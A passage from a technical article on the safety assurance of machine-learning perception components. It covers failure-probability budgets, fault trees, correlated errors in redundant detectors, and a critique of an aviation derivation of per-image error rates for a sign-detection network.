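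Testing subgroups properly usually means collecting more examples of the rare ones than random sampling would provide. Gauerhof and colleagues require comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature, and the technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests raising the share of rare, high-impact events in proportion to their risk. Both are sensible, but the raw error rate on such a test set is not the failure probability in use. For example, a component might miss 0.05% of clearly visible signs and 6% of partly hidden ones, when 2% of signs in use are partly hidden. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses about 3%. Weighted by their real shares, the two rates give 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0017. The component therefore meets an overall bound of 0.002, but it would exceed the same bound for partly hidden signs by a factor of thirty.

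Deciding where to stop dividing is harder. Every extra subgroup needs enough test data to support its own bound. At the extreme, each image is its own subgroup with a failure probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the developer has returned to the deterministic table at the start. The practical limit is groups that someone can describe in advance and that matter to the people exposed, such as crouching workers, wheelchair users or signs in fog.

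Shahbeigi and colleagues add a rule that developers must eliminate failures that are certain to recur, and must repeat the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure. The rule makes good sense for subgroups. If testing shows that the detector nearly always misses people who crouch at night, the developer should retrain it, add a sensor or exclude night work from the operating domain, even if the average failure rate is still within its bound. The rule would forbid every miss if it were applied literally to a fixed network, because such a network repeats each miss whenever it is given the same image.

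## Dividing the permitted failure probability among components

In a real project, a limit such as 0.002 on missed stop signs depends on how much harm people will accept from the whole machine. The camera component gets only part of that allowance.

### Where the top figure comes from

A *risk acceptance criterion* is a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) lists the three criteria allowed under the EU's mandatory method for railway changes: following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, and estimating the risk explicitly. Codes of practice for conventional equipment don't specify an error rate for neural networks, and often there is no similar system to compare a network with because no earlier machine did the same job. Developers of learned components therefore usually need to estimate the risk explicitly and have a figure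 to compare the estimate with.

The simplest source for that figure is a fixed tolerable risk. For example, an authority might decide that no member of the public should face more than a 10⁻⁶ chance of death per year from an installation. Authorities disagree on such limits. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* found significant differences in practice among the seven member states it reviewed.

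Under *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM), a new system must not significantly increase the risk to the population group with the lowest death rate, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in Assuring Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. For example, if that group's death rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and a single system may add at most a twentieth of that, the limit is 10⁻⁵ a year.

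A *positive risk balance* means the machine causes less harm than people doing the same job. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), the United Nations and EU rules on automated driving both use human performance as the baseline. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate such a baseline in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres driven in 2019.

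This comparison of the criteria is for someone who spends 300 hours a year in an automated car that averages 50 km/h. Dividing the yearly limits by 300 and multiplying the German rate per kilometre by 50 gives limits per hour. The last column assumes that every dangerous failure kills one person.

| Criterion | Permitted deaths per hour of driving | Matching SIL range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10⁻⁶ a year | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
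| MEM, at 10⁻⁵ a year | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| Risk balance: as safe as the average driver | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Risk balance: ten times as safe | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

The strictest and most lenient figures differ by a factor of 60. The comparison is rough because the German rate covers all road deaths, while the first two limits apply to the risk to one individual.

A human baseline also depends on which humans and which roads it covers. German motorways had 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres, so a car that drives itself only on motorways should meet a limit almost four times stricter per kilometre. For this reason, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a generic national fatality rate. It adds that a car could improve the average while putting pedestrians at greater risk, and that developers might compare it only with unimpaired drivers. The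 EU rule, unlike the UN regulation, ties its criteria to the operating domain.

Gottschalk and colleagues then tighten the baseline by assuming that people will want robots to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, and by giving perception between a tenth and a half of the total risk. The resulting limit for perception is between 4 × 10⁻¹² and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre. This factor of 50 comes entirely from the two assumptions, which they call ad hoc. For a job that people already do, a human baseline from the same operating domain is the easiest figure to defend, but it needs a separate limit for any group onto whom the machine might shift the risk.

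### Passing the figure down a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches down to the component failures that could cause it. Zhao and colleagues build theirs from a hazard and operability study, in which a team uses guide words such as "no" or "too much" to look for departures from the intended behaviour. The causes, including specific kinds of misclassification, go at the bottom of the tree. Engineers can then calculate upward from known failure probabilities, or start with the permitted figure at the top and try different ways of dividing it among the components. If no division is practical, they improve a component, which for a network may mean several rounds of retraining.

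The probabilities of several causes add if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and multiply if the causes are independent and must all occur together to produce it.

Suppose the hand-fed blade is allowed to fail to stop on at most one approach in 1,000. Two contactors, the switches that carry the motor current, are wired in series, so either can cut the power. Each sticks with probability 0.005.

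| Cause | Probability per approach |
|---|---|
| The brake fails | 0.0001 |
| Both contactors stick (0.005 × 0.005) | 0.000025 |
| The camera or computer breaks down | 0.0002 |
| Margin | 0.0002 |
| The detector misses the person | 0.000475 |
| **Total** | **0.001** |

The detector gets the remaining failure probability, which is less than half the total. This limit applies to each approach, so it covers all the images the camera takes as a person walks up. Civil aviation follows the same steps but adds a conversion, for example from a limit per flight hour on an aircraft braking function to an error rate per image.

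The margin allows for unlisted causes and for estimates that are too optimistic. It matters most where the tree multiplies probabilities, because multiplying can understate the result unless the causes are independent. If a power surge makes both contactors stick on one approach in 5,000, that event alone has a probability of 0.0002, which is eight times the product in the table and would use up the whole margin. Adding probabilities never understates the total, even for related causes, because it only counts some occasions twice.

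### The SIL 1 example and the α + 2γ split

Braband and Schäbe divide a budget in this way for a SIL 1 function with a learned classifier. They determine the SIL before considering the control system's technology, so a neural network needs the same SIL as a relay circuit would. SIL 1 permits a PFD of up to 0.1, and they allocate 0.05 to hardware failures and 0.05 to the algorithm.

The algorithm is their left-or-right sorter, which outputs "right" whenever its measurement exceeds a boundary *z*. Suppose that calling a "left" object "right" is the dangerous error. If measurements of "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the probability of that error is

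α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The developer has to estimate *m* and σ from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each with a pessimistic value, its upper confidence bound, before calculating α. Each bound has a probability γ of being too low. With two bounds, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 2γ. They then require

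α + 2γ ≤ 0.05,

and choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

For example, if a sample of 100 "left" objects has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the upper bounds at γ = 0.0125 are about 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation. To keep α at 0.025, the developer must put the boundary at 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19 = 2.56. The boundary would be at 1.96 if the distribution were known exactly, and at about 2.13 with a sample of 1,000. A boundary further out makes the system classify more "right" objects as "left", which is harmless here but could cause more needless stops.

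The questionable step is adding α and γ, because α is a rate of wrong outputs, whereas γ is how often a statistical procedure gives a bound that does not hold. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that treating γ as the probability that the true value lies outside the interval is a Bayesian interpretation and needs an appropriate *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what the engineer believed before seeing the data.

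On that interpretation, the sum is valid. Suppose that after seeing the data, the engineer is entitled to believe with probability at least 1 − 2γ that the true error probability is no more than α. In the remaining cases, assume the worst, that the classifier is wrong every time. Then

P(next demand fails) ≤ (1 − 2γ) × α + 2γ ≤ α + 2γ.

With the numbers above, the middle expression is 0.975 × 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.0494. This value is very cautious because a classifier that slightly exceeds its bound will still be right most of the time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a general method of this kind, which considers every prior that fits the assessor's partial beliefs and takes the worst result. For normally distributed data, a standard prior expressing near-ignorance reproduces Braband and Schäbe's bounds exactly,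 so the addition is sound in their example.

Without a prior, α + 2γ bounds only the average error probability of all the classifiers that many developers would produce if each drew a fresh sample and set the boundary by this method. But real projects discard candidates that fail a test, and the average over the survivors can be much worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate networks take a test that wrongly passes a bad network 2.5% of the time. If 990 of them fail on a fifth of demands and the other 10 never fail, about 25 bad networks pass along with the 10 good ones. The average failure probability of the networks that pass is then about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 that the sum appears to guarantee. If 990 were good and 10 bad, the average would be about 0.00005. The average therefore depends heavily on the share of good candidates, which is the kind of information a prior supplies.

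The addition also rules out ordinary confidence levels. A total confidence of 95% adds 0.05 to the sum, which is the algorithm's entire permitted failure probability at SIL 1. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe quote a limit of 0.0001. Dividing it in the same proportions would leave 0.000025 for α and require γ to be 0.0000125. It is usually clearer to state the failure probability and the confidence level separately, as in the stop-sign requirement, and to add them only when there is a prior that an assessor can examine.

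### Two redundant channels

With a single channel, the network has to meet the algorithm's whole share of the budget by itself. A designer can relax this by adding a second camera and network and stopping the blade if either detects a person. Both must now miss the person for the blade to keep turning. If each misses with probability 0.01 and the misses are independent, the probability of a joint miss is

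0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a *common cause*, something that makes both channels fail at once. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108,

almost eleven times the independent figure. Better channels make the discrepancy larger. At 0.001 each, the independent calculation gives one in a million, but the common causes alone contribute one in 10,000.

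The second channel can also reduce production. If each channel stops the blade needlessly for 1% of empty scenes, the pair may do so for up to 2%.

For networks, Gottschalk and colleagues measure the dependence as a correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both networks fail on exactly the same inputs. For two networks with the same failure probability *p*,

P(both fail) = ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*².

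They trained pairs of small image-recognition networks on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. When the two networks learned from the same examples, the correlation of their errors was 0.71. When they learned from separate halves of the data, it was still 0.58. Changing the starting weights or adding a layer to one network made almost no difference. Assuming that these correlations also applied to detectors that miss 1% of people, the second network would help very little:

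| Correlation of errors | Both miss, at 0.01 each | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 0.58 (separate data) | 0.0058 | 1.7 times |
| 0.71 (same data) | 0.0071 | 1.4 times |

Even the gain from separate data is doubtful. In the experiment, the networks with separate data were also less accurate, at 89.7% against 91.2%. With those accuracies, the formula gives a joint error rate of about 6.5% in both cases, so the lower correlation did not reduce the errors that matter to a redundant system. Gottschalk and colleagues could also reduce the average correlation to zero by penalising shared errors in training, but this made the individual networks worse.

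### Why trained models fail together

Networks trained on the same data inherit the same gaps and wrong labels. If hardly any training images show people crouching at night, all the networks learn little about them. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that similar algorithms also lead to similar errors. On a set of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model. An extra layer therefore adds little diversity, and a different type of model may add more. Li, Sarna and Lin also warn that models adapted from one large pre-trained model are likely to inherit its defects.

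Models built with separate data and different algorithms can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for any model. Suppose 2% of images show someone in deep shadow, whom a newly trained network misses with probability 0.4, and it misses people in the other images with probability 0.002. Its overall miss rate is about 0.01. Even if two such networks fail independently within each group of images, both miss a person with probability 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032. This is about 32 times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The robot's repeated attempts at planning a path failed together in cramped layouts for the same reason.

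More accurate models will not necessarily fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate language models had more correlated errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another.

Using different types of sensor helps more, although the evidence still does not support assuming that their failures are independent. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. Both missed 31.2%, compared with the 21% expected if their misses were independent. Within 10 metres, both missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 2.9%.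 These rates are high partly because many of the objects were distant and because the test counts a detection as a miss if its position is too inaccurate. The implied correlations between the detectors' misses, about 0.4 overall and 0.16 within 10 metres, are well below those for the letter-recognition networks.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes where sensor diversity works and where it fails. Low sunlight can blind a camera without affecting a radar. But a software fault may freeze or delay the data before the system combines the measurements, and some faults arise from bad weather combined with worn or misaligned equipment and look like ordinary clutter.

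A safety argument should therefore treat independence as a claim that needs evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for a British defence laboratory, give an example with two detectors that each find 85% of vehicles. They put the chance that both miss a vehicle at 2%, and support this with an analysis of test results showing that the failures are independent. If the failures had a correlation of 0.4, the chance would be over 7%.

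Successive images from one camera provide even less diversity. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions in Highly Automated Driving*, Si, Krini and colleagues (2022) propose accepting a pedestrian detection if it appears in at least two of three frames. They calculate that this raises a score of 90.2% to 97.3%, but that result depends on treating the frames as independent. The 90.2% is also an *average precision*, which summarises a detector's performance over many thresholds and is not the probability of detecting a pedestrian.

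Redundancy can still be worthwhile when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows this for conventional software. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues had AI coding agents write the program and ran 48 versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

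Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The vote worked well against mistakes that only one version made. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed only 419 times. But the vote could not correct mistakes that two members of a trio shared. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have left fewer than one failure per million.

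Redundancy does not reduce the total amount of testing. A failure probability of 0.01 for each channel is much easier to demonstrate than 0.0001 for the system, but designers must also show that the channels fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For a joint limit of 0.0001, their formulas give roughly 27,000 to 138,000 examples for the correlation and 30,000 to 92,000 failure-free examples for the direct test, depending on the confidence level. It is simpler to write the requirement for the pair, run both channels on the same inputs and count the inputs on which both fail.

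### Taking the safety role away from the AI

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment of the model. The first is to give it no safety role, provided a risk analysis confirms that its errors have no critical consequences. This is normally the case for an assistance system that a person can always override. The AI then needs no SIL or failure budget. In the blade example, the camera could only count finished pieces or give an extra warning. A cover or light curtain would have to protect the workers, and they could no longer feed material by hand while the blade turns. Where the argument relies on a human override, someone must also watch the machine constantly and have time to react.

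The second is to add a conventional protective channel, a simpler system with the required SIL that checks every dangerous decision against simpler rules and blocks any that could cause harm. The technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a similar supervision function, which keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a rule that limits a car's speed if the network finds no traffic light where the map shows one.

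In the fault tree, the network must now give a dangerous output and the checker must fail to block it. Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous output, *c* the share of such outputs that the checker's rules can recognise, and *q* the probability that the checker fails when it should act. If the checker's failures are independent of the network's errors, then

P(hazard) = *p* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *q*].

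With *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.001 and rules that cover every dangerous output, the result is 0.00001. If the rules miss 5% of the dangerous outputs, it is about fifty times higher, at 0.00051, and even perfectly reliable checker hardware would only lower it to 0.0005. This is why Braband and Schäbe require the simpler system to check all dangerous decisions. A network that flags its own doubtful outputs can reduce *p*, but only for the errors it flags.

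Each dangerous output from the network is a demand on the checker. If these outputs occur once in ten years and the checker has a PFD of 0.01, a hazard occurs on average once in a thousand years. If they occur every week, the checker is in high-demand operation, like the guard on the blade, and must meet the whole function's target with no credit for the quality of the network.

This protection limits the machine to actions that the simpler rules classify as safe. For example, a warehouse vehicle might use a network to detect whether a pedestrian is giving way, so that the vehicle can drive on as a human driver would. If a laser scanner stops the vehicle whenever anyone is within range, the vehicle stops even when the network has correctly detected that the pedestrian is giving way. Reducing the scanner's range lets the vehicle drive on in some of these cases, but the range must still exceed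 the vehicle's stopping distance.

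## Worked example: from an aircraft safety objective to a per-image error rate

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives an error rate per image from an aviation requirement that sets a limit per flight hour, showing every step. The requirement is for a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area it must not enter. Most of the derivation is sound, but it assumes that a network's errors on consecutive images are independent, which is not true for a real camera.

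### The system and the effect of a failure

Airports mark these areas with "No Entry" signs. A pre-processing stage converts video from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft into a sequence of images. A neural network classifies each image as "sign" or "no sign". A post-processing stage checks whether 12 consecutive outputs are enough to confirm a sign. If so, a controller sends an alert to the aircraft's flight warning system. Pai treats the pre-processing, network and post-processing as a single learned component. The controller can also apply the brakes, but the analysis covers only the alert.

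The number 12 follows from the time available. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), an aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds that a pilot may need to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The component has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *WG 114 TechTalk 2 Casestudy* describes a forerunner of the system, which needed a camera that takes at least ten images a second. At that rate, a camera takes 12 images in 1.2 seconds.

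A missing alert could contribute to an aircraft entering a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or rolling onto a road. The safety assessment still rates the failure as minor, because pilots already look out for the signs and slow down, and the alert matters only when they are distracted. Minor failures have effects such as a slight reduction in safety margins or a slight increase in the crew's workload. American guidance for small aeroplanes allows a minor failure to have a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

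The rating depends on what the aircraft does with the output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector with several possible uses. If its output helps steer an autonomous aircraft, the detector may need development assurance level A or B, the two strictest.

### From the flight to a single sign

Pai keeps the failure budgets from an earlier analysis of this system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

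| Limit | Applies to | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per flight hour | The alert function | The failure is minor because the pilot is the main safeguard |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | Signs that the learned component misses | The other causes in the fault tree stay within their own shares |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | The same misses, after halving | An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average |

The average flight lasts four hours, so the first limit is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight, and the learned component's share is a tenth of that. The other causes include hardware faults and malfunctions of the warning system. Pai follows aviation practice in leaving errors in conventional software out of the fault tree, but includes the network's errors.

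The last step has a problem with units. Pai gives the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ "per flight" and "per taxi operation", but dividing by two signs gives a limit per sign, and the later calculation also concerns one sign. The difference matters at a larger airport, because if an aircraft passes six No Entry signs per flight, the limit for each sign falls to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵.

### Six detections in twelve images

The post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

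P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. (Pai prints the last exponent as *n* − 1 instead of *n* − *i*, but this is a misprint that does not affect the results.)

At *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. At *p* = 0.124, the total reaches the limit of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. So a network that misses a sign in one image out of ten appears good enough for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

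The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that cause a failure | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.172 |

### Requirements for the component, the network and the test

Pai turns these results into ten requirements. Several state the same limit twice, once for misses and once for detections.

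| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole component | Probability of missing a sign below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so probability of detecting it at least 0.9998 |
| Post-processing | Confirm a sign at six or more detections, and do not confirm it at seven or more misses |
| Network, per image | Miss probability at most 0.1, so detection probability at least 0.9 |
| Network, per sequence of 12 | Share of missed images at most 0.187 |
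| Network, in use | Generalisation error at most 0.124 |
| Network, on test data | Miss rate at most 0.1, so recall at least 0.9 |

The margin between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for the difference between the rate measured in a test and the true rate in use. Pai also uses this margin to calculate a test size of 26,393 independent images.

The limit of 0.187 does not fit with the others. It is the average number of misses at *p* = 0.1 plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. If it applies to every sequence, it allows only two misses per sequence, although the confirmation rule allows six. A network with independent misses at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1 would break this requirement on about one sign in nine. The limit would be more useful as a warning level that prompts an investigation.

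### Corrections to the earlier analysis

Dmitriev and colleagues calculated a per-image miss rate of up to 0.19, with five detections needed for confirmation. They used the Poisson distribution, which models the number of events that occur independently at a fixed average rate and approximates the binomial well when each event is rare. Pai considers this choice poorly justified because there are 12 images, each with two possible outcomes, so the binomial itself should be used.

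At a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial probability of eight or more misses is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives about 2.5 × 10⁻³, roughly six times as high. Both exceed the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The binomial result matches the budget for the whole flight before it is divided between two signs, so a miss rate of 0.19 would be acceptable only if an aircraft met one sign per flight.

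Pai also corrects the fault tree. The earlier analysis treated a missing alert as a *loss* of the alert function, as if the equipment had stopped working. But the network can miss a sign while all the equipment is working. Pai therefore classes a missing alert as a *malfunction*, along with an alert given when there is no sign. A self-test will not detect a missed sign, though it may detect a failed computer.

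A third change moves the confirmation rule from the braking controller into the learned component. The component then outputs a confirmed sign instead of a list of results for single images, so its failure probability can refer to a whole sign.

### When consecutive images fail together

Assuming that misses are independent makes almost any safety objective look attainable. If the limit were a million times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sign, the binomial formula would only reduce the permitted miss rate per image from 0.124 to 0.016. But the 12 images span little more than a second, so if low sun, a dirty lens or a faded sign causes a miss in the first image, the same cause is probably still there in the last.

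In the extreme case, the network misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and detects the other 90% in every image. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the component misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. The table compares this case with other patterns that have the same miss rate per image.

| Pattern of misses, at 0.1 per image on average | Share of signs missed | Multiple of the limit |
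|---|---|---|
| Never more than two misses per sign | 0 | 0 |
| Independent misses | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of 0.01 between images | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between images | 0.008 | 41 |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, independent misses for the rest | 0.01 | 50 |
| All 12 images fail or succeed together | 0.1 | 500 |
| Either no misses or exactly seven | 0.17 | 857 |

In the two rows with a correlation, each sign has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 0.1. A correlation of only 0.01 removes nearly all the margin. Cao and colleagues' figures for a camera detector and a lidar detector imply a correlation of about 0.16 between their misses at close range. One network's misses on images of the same sign taken a tenth of a second apart are unlikely to be less correlated than the misses of two different sensors.

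The last row is worse than total dependence, in which the network misses a lost sign in every image. Seven misses are enough to lose a sign, so for a given miss rate, the network loses the most signs when it misses each lost sign exactly seven times and never misses the others.

Measurements on road signs confirm that the problem is large. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a network on series of ten images taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. It misclassified 7.89% of the images. Taking the most common answer over all ten roughly halved the error rate, to 3.69%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have reduced it more than a hundredfold, to at most about 0.055%, because the vote can fail only if at least five of the ten answers are wrong.

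The experiment's figure may be wrong for an airport. Groß and colleagues added rain, darkness, dirt and other disturbances to the images artificially and kept most of them constant within a series. This created some of the dependence, although real rain and dirt also last longer than a second.

Similar calculations for cars have the same weakness. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and detects it by lidar. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more can interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. The paper therefore bounds the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. With pessimistic miss rates of 0.067 in ordinary scenes and 0.11 in crowded ones, the binomial formula, which treats misses as independent, gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. But the paper acknowledges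 that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. If one car in a thousand were like this, such cars would add 10⁻³ to the probability per approach, ten times the calculated total.

They propose using different formulas for different causes of error. They treat position errors from rain or snow as independent between frames, and errors from a car's reflective surface as persistent. In the aircraft example, an engineer could likewise estimate the share of signs that the network misses throughout an approach, and apply the binomial formula only to the rest. The share missed throughout would have to stay below one sign in 5,000, whatever the miss rate on the others.

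Wrongly assuming independence can also cause errors while a system is running. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that is still present when a lidar detector misses it for three time steps, probably because it is distant and black. A tracker that assumes misses are independent, each with probability 0.05, lowers its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. If the tracker allows for cars that stay undetectable for a while, the estimate falls only to 0.875.

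### Whether the per-image rate guarantees the objective

Pai answers the objection about independence by saying that the binomial model is for specifying the requirements, not verifying them. Testers must check all ten requirements on realistic, correlated data. Pai nevertheless concludes that the requirements "meet the allocated QSO [quantitative safety objective] by construction". Pai argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong, so a component that meets requirements derived from random behaviour should also meet the objective.

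This conclusion does not hold for the per-image requirements. As the table shows, a network can meet a miss rate of 0.1 and still behave worse than the random model, because its misses can be concentrated on a few signs. The requirement on the whole component guarantees the objective only because it restates the objective. The derivation does not guarantee that a network with a recall of 0.9 will meet that requirement.

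A network does not have to meet the per-image figures, although Pai also claims that they are the minimum it must achieve. Suppose a network misses the first two images of every approach, when the sign is small and far away, and detects the sign in the other ten. Its miss rate of 0.167 exceeds the limits of 0.1 and 0.124, but the component still confirms every sign. This pattern is plausible because the error rate that Groß and colleagues measured also fell as the car approached and the sign grew larger in the image.

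The length of a run of missed detections can matter more than the total number of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions. Even at a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

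A low enough per-image limit guarantees the objective without assuming independence. Each missed sign requires at least seven missed images, so the share of missed signs cannot exceed 12*p*/7. To keep this bound below 2 × 10⁻⁴, *p* must be below about 0.00012, which is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124. Few developers could meet this limit, and it would remove most of the benefit of combining images.

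The practical solution, as with the stop signs, is to test whole approaches. Testers run the complete component, including the confirmation rule, on recordings and count the signs it fails to confirm. Each approach then counts as one observation instead of 12. For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, they need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The approaches should cover different signs, airports, weather and light, because a thousand passes of one sign on a clear afternoon provide little evidence of how the component handles a faded sign in the rain.

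The per-image figure is still useful during development because a developer can measure it after each round of training without collecting thousands of approaches. A sudden rise in the miss rate is a good reason to look for the cause. The per-image figure should be a design target, but acceptance should depend on the test on whole signs.

### False alarms

Pai's calculation covers only scenes that contain a No Entry sign, and assumes that nothing else in view resembles one. It therefore leaves out false alarms, even though the fault tree counts them as malfunctions of the learned component. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic as a result and plans to extend the model to include false alarms.

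The whole limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ currently goes to missed signs. If half of it went to false alarms, the permitted miss rate would fall from 0.124 to 0.111, still assuming independence. That change is small, but the false-alarm requirement could be much harder to meet because the component has many chances to raise a false alarm. At ten images a second, a 15-minute taxi produces 9,000 images, or 750 separate groups of 12. Limiting false alarms to one in 10,000 such taxi operations would allow only one false confirmation in 7.5 million groups.

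The confirmation rule also trades missed signs against false confirmations. Suppose the network falsely detects a sign in 5% of empty images, independently from one image to the next. Requiring five detections instead of six, as Dmitriev and colleagues did, would make a false confirmation about 17 times as likely. In practice, false detections persist across images, as misses do, and a red advertising panel beside the taxiway could produce 12 in a row. If the system only alerts the crew, false confirmations might just annoy them and teach them to ignore it. If it brakes automatically, false confirmations would be a hazard, as they are in a car.

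## Decisions from scores and prediction sets with a stated error rate

Pai's requirements treat the airport network's output as either "sign" or "no sign". Most classifiers compute a score first. A designer can use data to choose the rule for acting on that score, and so build a permitted error rate into the component before anyone tests the finished system.

### Calibrated scores

If a person detector is calibrated, 90% of the images it scores at 0.9 contain a person. To check this, a tester runs the detector on labelled images not used in its training, groups them by score and counts how many in each group contain a person. Suppose the camera at the blade supplies 14,000 such images, four-fifths of them taken during the day.

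| Average score | Images | Images with a person | Share with a person | Share by day | Share at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 89% | 94% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated overall, but 6% of the night images with a score of 0.02 contain a person, three times as many as the score indicates. The more numerous day images hide the discrepancy.

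Calibration also depends on how often people are present. Suppose the factory changes its layout and the odds that someone is near the blade rise tenfold, while people and empty scenes look the same as before. About 17% of the images scored at 0.02 would then contain a person. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) explains why such errors matter when an aircraft must decide whether to continue or abort a landing. Even a bad prediction can be useful if the designer knows how its errors are distributed, but an overconfident one can be catastrophic.

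Good calibration does not limit the miss rate either. If the blade stops only at scores of 0.30 and above, the detector misses the 200 people in the first row, or 6.9% of the 2,900 in the table. At night it misses 15.9%. To control the miss rate, the designer has to look at the scores of the images that contain people.

### Choosing a threshold from the permitted miss probability

Let the blade stop whenever the score is at least *t*. Then

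P(miss) = P(score < *t*, given a person),

P(false alarm) = P(score ≥ *t*, given no person).

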